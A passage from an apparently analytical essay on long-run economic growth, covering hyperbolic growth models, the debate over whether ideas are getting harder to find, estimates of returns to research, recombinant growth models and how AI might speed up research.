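The years since then are a harder test. At the crossover in 2020, the fitted model puts growth midway between the farming and industrial rates, at about 5.5% a year, but world output doubled from 2000 to 2019, which is under 4% a year. When Hanson tested his method on data up to 1900, it got the industrial growth rate about right but put the transition 40 years too late, so he already considered its dates less reliable than its rates.

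Hanson also estimated that a fourth era would have a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks if the next jump resembled earlier ones. The range is narrow because he had only three earlier jumps to use, and all three happened to be of similar size. One of them was the jump from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human economy.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to a single law of accelerating growth and added randomness to it. Earlier authors mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. In Roodman's model, random shocks occur at every moment and their effects persist, so an epidemic that delays an invention changes all later growth. The actual record is one of many histories the law could have produced, and he can calculate how unusual each observation is.

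Using estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman finds that the growth rate rises with the 0.55 power of output, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth exponent in the notation used so far is 1.55. Doubling output raises the growth rate by 46%, and each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. In the model, starting from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about $10^{-69}$.

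That probability assumes that the model is correct, and the recent data give reasons to doubt it. Without the shocks, an exponent of 1.55 and a singularity 28 years away imply output growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate. Roodman reports that the growth surge of the 19th century and the stable growth of recent decades are both hard to reconcile with the fit. He doesn't expect infinite output, and he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. It could grow enormously, with AI as the most plausible cause, or collapse if it undermines something it depends on, such as natural resources.

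### Why the loop broke

The slowdown is visible in the doubling times of world output. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists successive doublings since the year 0 that took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, the next took 20 years, and the one after that took longer.

Kremer's model can explain this once he drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly. Technology can in principle grow at any rate, but people can only have children so fast. If $\alpha$ is two-thirds, population must grow by 3% a year to hold income at subsistence while technology improves by 1% a year, and world population has never grown that fast. Income therefore starts to rise. At first, higher income improves nutrition, reduces deaths and speeds up population growth. Beyond a certain level, it slows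 population growth, as parents' time becomes more valuable, children need longer schooling, and families get smaller. Demographers call the fall from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition.

The acceleration thus removes one of its own causes, because more output no longer leads to more people. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, dates this break to about 1880 and notes that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900, as the theory predicts. World output kept accelerating until the 1970s partly because poorer countries were catching up and went through the transition later. With today's 8.3 billion people, Kremer's regression line would give population growth of over 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%.

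When population stops growing, the growth of technology depends on whether ideas get harder to find. In Kremer's simple model they don't, so technology grows exponentially with a constant population. The economist Charles Jones argued in the 1990s that this was too optimistic. Ord points out that in Jones's model, where research gets harder, a constant population can't sustain even exponential growth in ideas. Suppose again that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, and that technology starts out growing at 2% a year. With a constant population, it doubles after 50 years, and its growth rate has by then fallen to 1%.

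Jones later considered the worse case of a shrinking population. In the same example, if the population falls by 1% a year, technology never exceeds three times its starting level. Even if ideas never got harder to find, the limit would be about 7.4 times. Countries can postpone this stagnation by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't exceed 100%.

Economists have found it surprisingly hard to explain why growth has been so steady over the last two centuries. US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, but Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. He argues that standard models produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes that some input grows steadily. He therefore can't rule out that this steady growth is a temporary departure from a longer acceleration.

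### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, questioned whether the longer acceleration followed any single law in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020). He tested the claim that, until the 20th century, the economic growth rate was roughly proportional to the level of output. He thought ten thousand years of economic history were too complicated to model with one variable, a noise term and a few fixed parameters. In his view, Kremer's main regressions show only that population growth has increased, which everyone already knew.

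The data are weak. Kremer's population figures before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology rather than censuses. DeLong (1998) had to derive early output figures from population for periods with no economic records, so fitting a curve to both series does not provide two independent tests of it.

Garfinkel found it especially hard to attribute the Industrial Revolution to a smooth law of growth. Growth may have been accelerating for centuries beforehand, or it may have been low and irregular until something specific changed. He doubted that the estimates could distinguish between the two. He also collected radiocarbon research suggesting that the adoption of farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. Of the alternatives to hyperbolic growth, he thought it most likely that growth in each era was irregular but stayed below a rough upper limit.

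Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Strict proportionality means a growth exponent of 2, but Roodman's own estimate of 1.55 also leads to a singularity. He also defended Kremer's regressions because Kremer had checked whether departures from the fitted curve looked random. Without that check, a modeller can dismiss every departure as noise and claim that almost any curve fits. But Roodman conceded part of the point about the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than the model predicted, and the model gave a result that extreme a probability of about 0.1. That is only mild evidence against the model, but he accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes.

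Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, provisionally agreed that the data can't show whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution, but he disagreed about which explanation to prefer without that evidence. He argued that a model with three separate eras has more parameters to choose, so any particular version of it starts out less probable than a particular version of a simpler model. He also suggested how continuous growth could produce an apparent break. Suppose a region with 5% of world output grows at 2% a year while everywhere else grows at 0.1%. World growth rises from about 0.2% to about 1% after 150 years, even though neither part's growth rate has changed. This also weakens the case for Kremer's loop, because the world growth rate can rise without any region's growth feeding on itself.

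Garfinkel seems right about the shape of the curve. The estimates are too poor to establish a precise exponent, or to choose between a noisy hyperbola and a series of jumps. That choice matters less for the future than it appears, because, as Roodman points out, Hanson's eras would also lead to a singularity if they kept arriving at the same pace relative to their growth rates.

### From the record to a forecast

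Hyperbolas fitted to historical growth reach infinity at dates that differ by decades, depending on the data series and fitting method. The best hyperbola in Hanson's paper reaches infinity in 2004, von Foerster's in 2026 and Roodman's, at the median, in 2047. Actual growth has fallen below all three curves. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes growth over the last half-century as lagging very significantly behind the long-term trend.

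Roodman uses the hyperbola more modestly. Expected future output is infinite in his model, so he argues that anyone who gives the model even slight credence alongside a conventional forecast should take extreme outcomes more seriously. This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence. But the infinity doesn't show how much more seriously to take them, because it comes from the part of the curve where Roodman himself thinks the equation must fail.

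The record is more useful as evidence that growth rates can change. On any of these estimates, people in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous thousand years would have badly underestimated growth over the next three hundred. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory* (2020), Roodman's account of his work for general readers, adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. The current slowdown, however, can be traced to richer people having fewer children. Past acceleration gives little reason to expect more unless something else replaces population growth in the feedback loop, as some economists and AI researchers think AI could.

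## How research effort turns into new ideas

Kremer's model, in its simplest form, assumes that a given number of people improve technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced the technology already is. This assumption is one form of the idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the existing stock of ideas. Economists have argued since 1990 about which form fits real research, and several recent models of AI takeoff build on one of the forms they proposed.

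### Why ideas differ from other goods

Any number of people can use an idea at once, as Kremer's argument assumed, but only one farmer can drive a tractor at a time. A firm can therefore double its tractor output by building a second factory with the same machines and number of workers, without paying for a second design. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

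The same property makes research hard to fund. If competitors can copy a design freely, they will push the price down to the cost of building each tractor, and the inventor will never recover the cost of the design. Patents, trade secrets and public grants are ways to fund research despite this.

### Romer's model

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a growth model in which firms pay for research because patents let them charge more than the cost of production. New ideas in his model follow the equation

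$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A$$

where $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is the productivity of each one. As in Kremer's simplest model, technology grows at the rate $\delta L$, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. If 1,000 researchers raise technology by 2% this year, the same number will raise it by 2% in every later year, adding more in absolute terms because they have more knowledge to build on.

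Romer's equation also implies that 2,000 researchers would raise technology by 4% a year forever, which conflicts with the US record. Between 1948 and 2014, US research effort grew by an average of 5.15% a year, according to the data used in *Estimating Idea Production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024). Effort therefore rose roughly thirtyfold, and under Romer's equation the growth rate of technology should have risen by the same factor. The usual measure of technology in a whole economy is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. In the US it grew by an average of 1.41% a year over the same period, and more slowly after the early 1970s than before.

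### Jones's model

Charles Jones proposed a replacement in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

- $L$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is again a constant for their productivity.
- $\lambda$, the duplication parameter, measures how much extra simultaneous effort raises the rate of discovery. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. At $\lambda = 0.75$, twice as many researchers produce only 68% more progress per year.
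- $\beta$, the difficulty parameter, measures how fast research gets harder as technology advances. Ord calls this the fishing-out effect, by analogy with a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. At $\beta = 2.4$, a doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that a given research effort can produce by 81%.

Old ideas help the search for new ones by providing instruments and methods, but they also hinder it because nobody can make the same discovery again. The exponent on $A$, $1-\beta$, reflects the net effect. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the help outweighs the hindrance, so a fixed research effort adds more to $A$ each year, but the percentage gain falls. If $\beta$ is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too. Romer's equation is the special case $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

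With constant research effort, Jones's equation is the growth equation with exponent $p = 1-\beta$. Any positive $\beta$ therefore makes growth slower than exponential unless research effort increases.

To find how much growth a rising effort can sustain, divide both sides by $A$ to get the growth rate $g$:

$$g = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Suppose effort grows at the rate $n$. Then $L^{\lambda}$ grows at $\lambda n$ and $A^{\beta}$ grows at $\beta g$, so the growth rate itself changes at the proportional rate

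$$\frac{1}{g}\frac{dg}{dt} = \lambda n - \beta g$$

Growth is steady when the right-hand side is zero, which gives the long-run growth rate:

$$g^* = \frac{\lambda n}{\beta}$$

With $\lambda = 0.75$, $\beta = 2.4$ and research effort growing at 4% a year, technology grows at $0.75 \times 4\% / 2.4 = 1.25\%$ a year. The 4% is plausible, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of global research effort at less than 5% a year. At 1.25% a year, technology takes 55 years to double, and research effort must rise ninefold in that time to sustain the growth rate.

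Growth returns to its long-run rate of 1.25% after a disturbance. At 2%, research is getting harder faster than effort is rising, so growth slows. At 1%, the reverse is true and growth speeds up. Small departures from the long-run rate halve about every 23 years, so a country could spend decades above or below it.

If research effort stops growing in the same example, technology takes 143 years to double, and by then its growth rate has fallen to 0.24% a year. The next doubling takes about 750 years. Progress never stops completely in the equation, but growth this slow would look like stagnation to anyone living through it.

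The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research, $r$. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles, so the long-run growth rate is $rn$. In the example, $r$ is about 0.31, so doubling the input raises technology by 24%. This definition assumes that effort grows exponentially, so that annual and cumulative effort double together. A team of constant size that works for twice as long avoids the extra duplication and, in the long run, gains $1/\beta$ doublings, or 0.42 in the example.

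### Rival theories of growth

Romer and Jones disagree most clearly about what would happen if a government permanently doubled the number of researchers. In Romer's model, the growth rate of technology doubles permanently. In Jones's model, it jumps from 1.25% to 2.1% a year, then gradually falls back to 1.25%, leaving the level of technology 24% higher than it would otherwise have been. The figures for Jones's model use the same parameters as before and assume that research effort keeps rising by 4% a year after the doubling.

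Several economists responded to Jones in the late 1990s with models in which the number of products grows along with the population. Research on tractors doesn't improve shampoo, so progress in each product depends on how many researchers work on it. If the research workforce and the number of products both rise tenfold, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. These models keep Romer's assumption of constant returns within each product, while explaining why thirty times as many researchers didn't produce thirty times the growth.

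In an older approach, which Robert Solow made standard in the 1950s, technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model.

| Theory | Growth with constant research effort | Effect of a one-off doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Solow: technology from outside ($\lambda = 0$, $\beta = 0$) | steady | none |
| Romer ($\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | steady | growth rate doubles permanently |
| Jones ($\lambda$ up to 1, $\beta$ above 0) | fades towards zero | growth rises for a time, then returns to its old rate |
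| Growing number of products | steady | growth rises until the number of products catches up |

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

To test these theories, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with progress in several fields. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers:

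$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{g}{L}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries don't count as extra effort. Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by this number. It is constant in Romer's model. In Jones's model with $\lambda = 1$, it equals $\delta A^{-\beta}$ and falls as the level of technology, $A$, rises.

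Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grows by about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the paper's data as in the early 1970s. Since growth held steady, research productivity fell by the same factor, or about 7% a year.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity for seeds fell by about 5% a year. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose fairly steadily from the 1960s, but the research effort behind them grew much faster.

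"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the output of medical research in two ways. The first is the number of new drugs approved, which fell roughly fivefold per effective researcher between 1970 and 2015, or about 3.5% a year. The second is the years of life saved as deaths from cancer and heart disease declined. These results depend heavily on how research effort is measured. For cancer as a whole, years of life saved per scientific publication hardly fell, but years saved per clinical trial fell steeply.

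For the whole US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. The second number is larger because productivity growth also slowed. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year on average, so the country had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Research productivity can fall at similar rates in two areas with very different values of $\beta$. Chip density rose 35% a year while the productivity of chip research fell 7% a year, which gives a $\beta$ of about 0.2 if $\lambda$ is 1. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate a $\beta$ of about 3.1 on the same assumption. Doubling cumulative research would therefore increase chip density 32-fold but raise the economy's productivity by only 25%.

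Cunningham and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that the elasticity of progress with respect to existing technology ($1-\beta$ here) is "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The claim fits agriculture better than semiconductors, where the elasticity is about 0.8.

### Problems with measuring output and effort

Total factor productivity is whatever remains after economists have accounted for labour and capital, so it absorbs the errors in their other estimates. Erdil and colleagues give the example of China, where one source estimates that productivity grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004 and another estimates roughly zero. The second source's figure for China's output in 1978 is much higher. US figures are less controversial, but economists still disagree about how much growth came from better education, or from moving workers and capital to where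 they were more useful. The more growth these explain, the less remains for new ideas to explain, and the lower the estimate of $r$.

Research effort may be even harder to measure. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light but left it out because they couldn't build a matching measure of effort. Too many kinds of research had contributed, including work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Deciding which research to count also affects the results for the cases they kept. A researcher studying chess programs could count the people working on the best few programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts near zero, which makes research productivity appear to fall faster.

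Other omissions can instead make the measured fall in research productivity too small. For example, if better instruments and computers contributed to research, total research input grew faster than the number of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues can reply that they found declines in many fields with different measures, and that separate errors would be unlikely to push nearly all the results in the same direction. This is a good reply to most complaints about a single dataset, but it is weaker against an error that affects every field, for example if firms everywhere now label more of their ordinary engineering as research.

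### Less selective hiring

As the research workforce grows, it may also become less selective. If the most talented people become researchers first, each new recruit will tend to be less productive than the existing average, even if good ideas are as easy to find as ever. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu made this argument in 2023. If they are right, the number of researchers grows faster than effective research effort.

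Dividing research spending by wages partly corrects for differences in researchers' ability, because a less able researcher on half the usual salary counts as half a researcher. But Bloom and colleagues had to use the average earnings of college-educated men for the whole economy, and college graduates were a much smaller group in 1949 than in 2015. Pay may also be a poor measure of research talent.

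Weaker selection of researchers seems unlikely to explain the whole decline in research productivity. In chips, more than 18 researchers now do what one did in the early 1970s. If ideas were as easy to find as before and just one of today's researchers were as productive as the one in the 1970s, the rest would have to contribute nothing. Weaker selection could still explain a meaningful share of the decline, especially in fields that expanded quickly.

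### Effort spread over more products

The growing-variety models imply that figures for the whole economy can't show whether individual products are becoming harder to improve. If the numbers of researchers and products both rise tenfold, aggregate research productivity falls by a factor of ten, even though no individual product has become harder to improve.

Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies largely for this reason. Maize is one product, and its yields became harder to raise. They also found falling research productivity at most of the individual firms they studied. Their industry figures could still include some research spread across new products, since chipmakers produce many more kinds of chip than they did in 1971, but this effect would have to be very large to explain an 18-fold decline. The strongest version of the growing-variety theory, in which research within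 each product has constant returns, fits this evidence poorly. It is still possible that products multiply and each one also gets harder to improve.

### Percentages or absolute gains

Research productivity also depends on the unit of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an early version of the paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by the paper's measure but questions why that measure should be the benchmark. The paper treats progress as constant when technology improves by the same percentage each year. One could instead count absolute gains, such as the number of transistors added to each chip.

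Measuring research productivity by absolute gains instead of percentage growth reverses the result for chips, but not for the whole US economy. If chip density doubles every two years for 43 years, it rises about three million-fold, and the number of transistors added each year rises by the same factor. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. In the US economy, productivity rose about 2.5-fold from 1948 to 2014, while research effort rose thirtyfold. At a constant percentage growth rate, the absolute gain per unit of effort therefore fell to about a twelfth of its starting level.

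Erdil and colleagues suggest that Jones's equation is appropriate if $A$ is measured on a scale where exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth in $A$. Chess ratings don't meet this condition because Elo points are logarithmic, so they convert the ratings into computing efficiency, counting a gain of about 99 points as one doubling. Percentage growth also makes sense for the economy as a whole, because a 1% rise in productivity yields 1% more output from the same labour and capital. Whatever the unit, chipmakers needed an ever-larger workforce to maintain the same exponential trend.

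### Why the data rarely separate duplication from difficulty

The simplest way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. For the US from 1948 to 2014, this gives 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' $\beta$ of 3.1, with $\lambda$ assumed to be 1, gives a similar figure of 0.32. This method is exact only when both quantities grow at constant rates, and it doesn't give separate values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

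To estimate $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, Erdil and colleagues added random shocks to Jones's equation and used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. They used Bloom and colleagues' US data, which cover nearly every year since the war. The best fit was $\lambda = 1.33$ and $\beta = 5.42$, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 or 2 is easily compatible with these results.

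The uncertainty is so large because technology and research effort both rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. Suppose effort grows by exactly 4% a year and technology by exactly 1.25%. Then $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 2.4$ fit perfectly, but so do 0.375 and 1.2, or 1.5 and 4.8. All three pairs give the same $r$, and only a departure from the trend could distinguish them. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of US data contain about as much information for separating the parameters as three years of uncorrelated data would.

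If $\lambda$ is positive, the ratio is much easier to estimate, and Erdil and colleagues get a median $r$ of 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056. But the data only weakly support that condition. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, $\lambda$ came out negative in six, which would mean that more research slows progress. A separate statistical test could not rule out $\lambda = 0$ (p = 0.13), so these data alone can't exclude the possibility that US productivity would have grown just as fast without any increase in research.

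Few people doubt that research drives technology, and there are good reasons from outside the dataset to think it does. The result still matters because the claim that ideas are getting harder to find depends on measuring the right kind of effort. If Bloom and colleagues' measure has little to do with productivity growth, its rise is weak evidence that ideas have become harder to find. Erdil and colleagues think this strengthens earlier complaints that the findings change with the choice of input.

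The results were clearer for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Research effort was the number of tests per day, and output was the reduction in computing power needed to play at a given strength. These two series moved together much less closely than in the US data, which made the parameters easier to estimate separately. The estimates were 0.39 for $\lambda$, 0.48 for $\beta$ and 0.83 for $r$, with a standard error of 0.15 on $r$. The test for an effect of research effort gave a p-value of 0.004.

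Dividing efficiency growth of 55% a year by testing growth of 23% would have given a badly wrong $r$ of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. On the fitted values, a 23% annual rise in testing would eventually sustain efficiency growth of only 19% a year, so the 55% was temporary. The chess estimate could be too high or too low, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would make effort partly a result of progress.

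For many technologies, researchers have only a single average growth rate. In these cases, Erdil and colleagues start with a deliberately vague guess, a 90% range for $r$ from 0.03 to 37, and update it on that one observation. The range narrows to between 0.25 and 3.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation used in planning and logistics, and to between 1.3 and 6.9 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Their central estimates for two areas of AI are around 1.5. These ranges are based on the assumption that Jones's equation fits, which one observation can't test. The measure of effort is also crude, because it counts everyone who published a paper on the subject.

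Older estimates don't settle the values either. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects results from studies going back to the 1980s, most of which used patents as the measure of new ideas. Their estimates range from 0.10 to 0.85 for $\lambda$ and from 0.02 to 1.44 for $1-\beta$. The second range puts $\beta$ between about −0.4 and 1, far below the 3.1 from productivity data. When $\beta$ is about −0.4, existing ideas make new ones so much easier to find that growth accelerates with no extra researchers. The gap isn't a direct contradiction, because patents and productivity are different measures of technology. Patent counts also change with the law and firms' legal strategies, and they give trivial and important patents the same weight.

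Uncertainty about $\lambda$ hardly affects a forecast in which research effort keeps growing at its usual pace, as long as $r$ is right. But it matters a great deal if effort suddenly jumps. A tenfold increase would immediately raise the rate of discovery sevenfold if $\lambda$ is 0.85, but by only 26% if it is 0.10.

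## Converging technologies and the combination of ideas

Jones's equation allows existing ideas to help the search for new ones but doesn't explain how they help. A common explanation is that new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper and ink with a wine press, and Edison came up with domestic electric lighting by combining his light bulb with the existing idea of a gas network.

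If new ideas come from combining existing ones, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs and 100 ideas make 4,950, so a tenfold increase in ideas gives 110 times as many pairs. If a fixed share of all possible pairs turned into new ideas each year, technology would follow the growth equation with an exponent of about 2, the same as in Kremer's model of population. If larger combinations are included, ten ideas form 1,013 sets of two or more, and 100 ideas form about $10^{30}$.

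Knowledge hasn't exploded like this, and the economist Martin Weitzman suggested why in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compares research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to breed better ones. Potential ideas are abundant, he argues, so the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn them into usable ones.

A laboratory that can test 50 pairs of ideas a year would get through the 45 pairs from ten ideas in under a year, but the 4,950 pairs from 100 ideas would take it 99 years. If one pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea, the laboratory gains one idea every two years, however many pairs are waiting. That new idea can be paired with each of the 100 old ones, which adds 100 pairs to the queue, as many as the laboratory tested in those two years. The backlog therefore never shrinks, and progress depends entirely on how much testing the laboratory can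 do.

### How rare are good combinations?

If Weitzman is right, combinations play almost no role in setting the growth rate. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, calls this disappointing and tries to give them a larger role. In his model, ideas are recipes, and each of $N$ ingredients can be included or left out, so there are $K = 2^N$ possible recipes. The quality of each recipe is an independent random draw, and the economy uses only the best recipe found so far.

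After $K$ recipes, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about $1/K$, whatever the distribution of quality. The distribution does affect how much better the new best recipe is. If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which very good recipes are rare, the best of $K$ recipes is roughly $\ln K$ times as good as the average. With 10 ingredients the best recipe is about 7.5 times as good as the average, with 20 ingredients 14.4 times, and with 40 ingredients 28.3 times. Going from 10 to 40 ingredients increases the number of recipes from about a thousand to over a trillion, but the best one improves less than fourfold. Each doubling of the ingredients roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, technology grows exponentially at the same rate.

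Other distributions give very different results. The table assumes that the number of ingredients grows exponentially.

| Distribution of recipe quality | Growth of the best recipe |
|---|---|
| Gompertz (excellent recipes extremely rare) | linear |
| Normal | exponential, at half the growth rate of ingredients |
| Exponential | exponential, at the growth rate of ingredients |
| Lognormal | faster than exponential |
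| Pareto (excellent recipes fairly common) | faster still |

Human lifespans, which demographers model with the Gompertz distribution, illustrate the first row. The oldest resident of a city of ten million is only slightly older than the oldest resident of a town of ten thousand. In the last two rows, the growth rate rises exponentially, as in Kurzweil's double exponential.

The model therefore allows almost any kind of growth, depending on how common the very best ideas are. Their frequency is hard to measure because, by definition, researchers have seen few of them. Jones prefers the thin-tailed distributions partly because they are standard, while an earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum needed a Pareto distribution to produce exponential growth.

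The two models also differ in how many new ideas exponential growth requires, which data can test. In Kortum's model, a constant number of valuable new ideas each year is enough, because each one improves technology by a sizeable percentage. In Jones's, individual improvements are small and their number has to keep rising. Annual counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, which favours Jones's model, though patent counts are an unreliable measure. A study by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas found that the share of US patents that combine existing technologies in a new way rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades, which supports the broader idea that combinations matter.

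Even with thin tails, sustained growth from combining ideas still requires a growing number of researchers. Jones assumes that researchers evaluate new ingredients at a rate given by an equation of the same form as his 1995 one, so the number of ingredients grows in the long run at $\lambda n/\beta$, where $\beta$ now measures how quickly ingredients get harder to evaluate. With a constant number of researchers, growth slows down as before.

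The model also assumes that a researcher who adds a forty-first ingredient learns the quality of another 1.1 trillion recipes at once. If each recipe instead needs its own experiment, and recipe quality is exponentially distributed, exponential growth in the number of experiments improves the best recipe only linearly. Jones's result therefore depends on some way of judging many recipes without testing each one. Human experts can do this to some extent. The economist George Akerlof is said to have objected to one of Paul Romer's early seminars on combinations by saying that most of them must be "like chicken ice cream", which people can reject without making it.

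### AI as a searcher of combinations

Machine learning could do the same for combinations that human experts can't judge by eye, such as drug molecules. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, put this into a growth model. Each researcher can reach only $A^{1-\beta}$ of the world's $A$ ideas, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so the accessible share shrinks as knowledge grows. With $\beta = 0.5$, a researcher can reach 10 ideas out of 100, but only 100 out of 10,000. The number of combinations available to each researcher is

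$$Z = 2^{A^{1-\beta}}$$

and $L$ researchers turn these combinations into new knowledge at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}\,\frac{Z^{\theta}-1}{\theta}$$

The new parameter $\theta$ measures how well researchers find the useful combinations. When the number of combinations is very large, increasing it by 1% leads to $\theta$% more discoveries. As $\theta$ falls to zero, the fraction becomes $\ln Z$ and the equation reduces to Jones's 1995 model.

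Even a small positive $\theta$ makes a large difference. If $\beta = 0.5$ and knowledge rises from 100 ideas to 10,000, a given number of researchers makes 10 times as many discoveries a year when $\theta = 0$. Because knowledge has risen 100-fold, its growth rate falls to a tenth of its earlier level. When $\theta = 0.1$, the same number of researchers makes about 1,000 times as many discoveries a year, and the growth rate rises about tenfold.

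AI tools that help researchers find relevant papers lower $\beta$ and so raise the long-run growth rate, $\lambda n/\beta$. With $\lambda = 0.75$ and research effort growing at 4% a year, cutting $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises long-run growth from 6% to 7.5%. Tools that raise $\delta$, the overall productivity of research, speed up growth only temporarily. AI that better predicts which combinations will work raises $\theta$, and its long-run effect depends on whether the improvement lasts. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the search eventually becomes too complex for any AI, so $\theta$ drifts back to zero and growth returns to Jones's rate. If $\theta$ instead stays even slightly above zero, the growth rate eventually rises without limit.

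They acknowledge that they chose this assumption partly to avoid unbounded growth, which would break any reasonable model. The choice is sensible, but it means the return to normal growth is an assumption of the model, not evidence about what AI will do.

Better search also changes which combinations people try. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how distant the ideas they combine are. Combining distant ideas succeeds less often but yields a bigger advance when it works. A successful firm has a monopoly until a rival's innovation displaces it. AI makes distant combinations relatively easier, which encourages firms to be more ambitious. But it also helps rivals, so each monopoly ends sooner. Radical advances shorten the monopoly further because they open up opportunities that attract more competitors.

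Under some conditions, firms aim for more distant combinations as AI takes over the first research tasks, then return to nearby ones as it takes over more. Overall progress can still speed up if the smaller innovations come more often. If firms go from two innovations a year that each add 5% to knowledge to four that each add 3%, annual growth rises from about 10% to 12.5%. In other cases, innovations shrink so much that growth slows. The economist Joshua Gans finds the opposite order in a different model, where modest AI favours incremental work and only highly capable AI makes novel research attractive. Theory doesn't yet reliably predict whether AI will move firms toward more distant combinations or nearer ones.

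Evidence from working scientists is also mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite an analysis by Hao and colleagues of natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. In it, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics studied narrowed by 4.63%. More productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so AI may not have caused the whole gap in output. If the narrowing is real, it matters for the models because, in Jones's terms, scientists would be testing more recipes made from slightly fewer ingredients.

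AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its genetic sequence, seems to have had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on those with known structures. The difference may arise because AlphaFold2 filled in missing data for neglected proteins, whereas many other methods work best where data are already plentiful. In drug discovery, AI has helped most with moderately novel drugs and at firms with enough expertise to discard its false leads.

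### The converging-technologies programme

All these models count ideas without distinguishing the fields they come from. Around 2000, a group of scientists and officials in the United States thought that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC) were about to combine. Mihail Roco, an engineer, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist, edited the best-known statement of this view, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report for the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. Proponents expected the fields to combine because researchers in all four increasingly worked at the scale of molecules or treated their subject as information.

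The report predicted that direct links between brains and machines would transform factory work, control cars and ensure military superiority. One contributor imagined a new sense that would let people take a book and "gulp it down". Kurzweil described a similar set of overlapping revolutions in *The Singularity Is Near*, covering genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with AI included under robotics. Spohrer and Engelbart (2003) linked the NBIC programme to accelerating progress in general, and warned that improvements in human performance had also created new problems and aggravated old ones.

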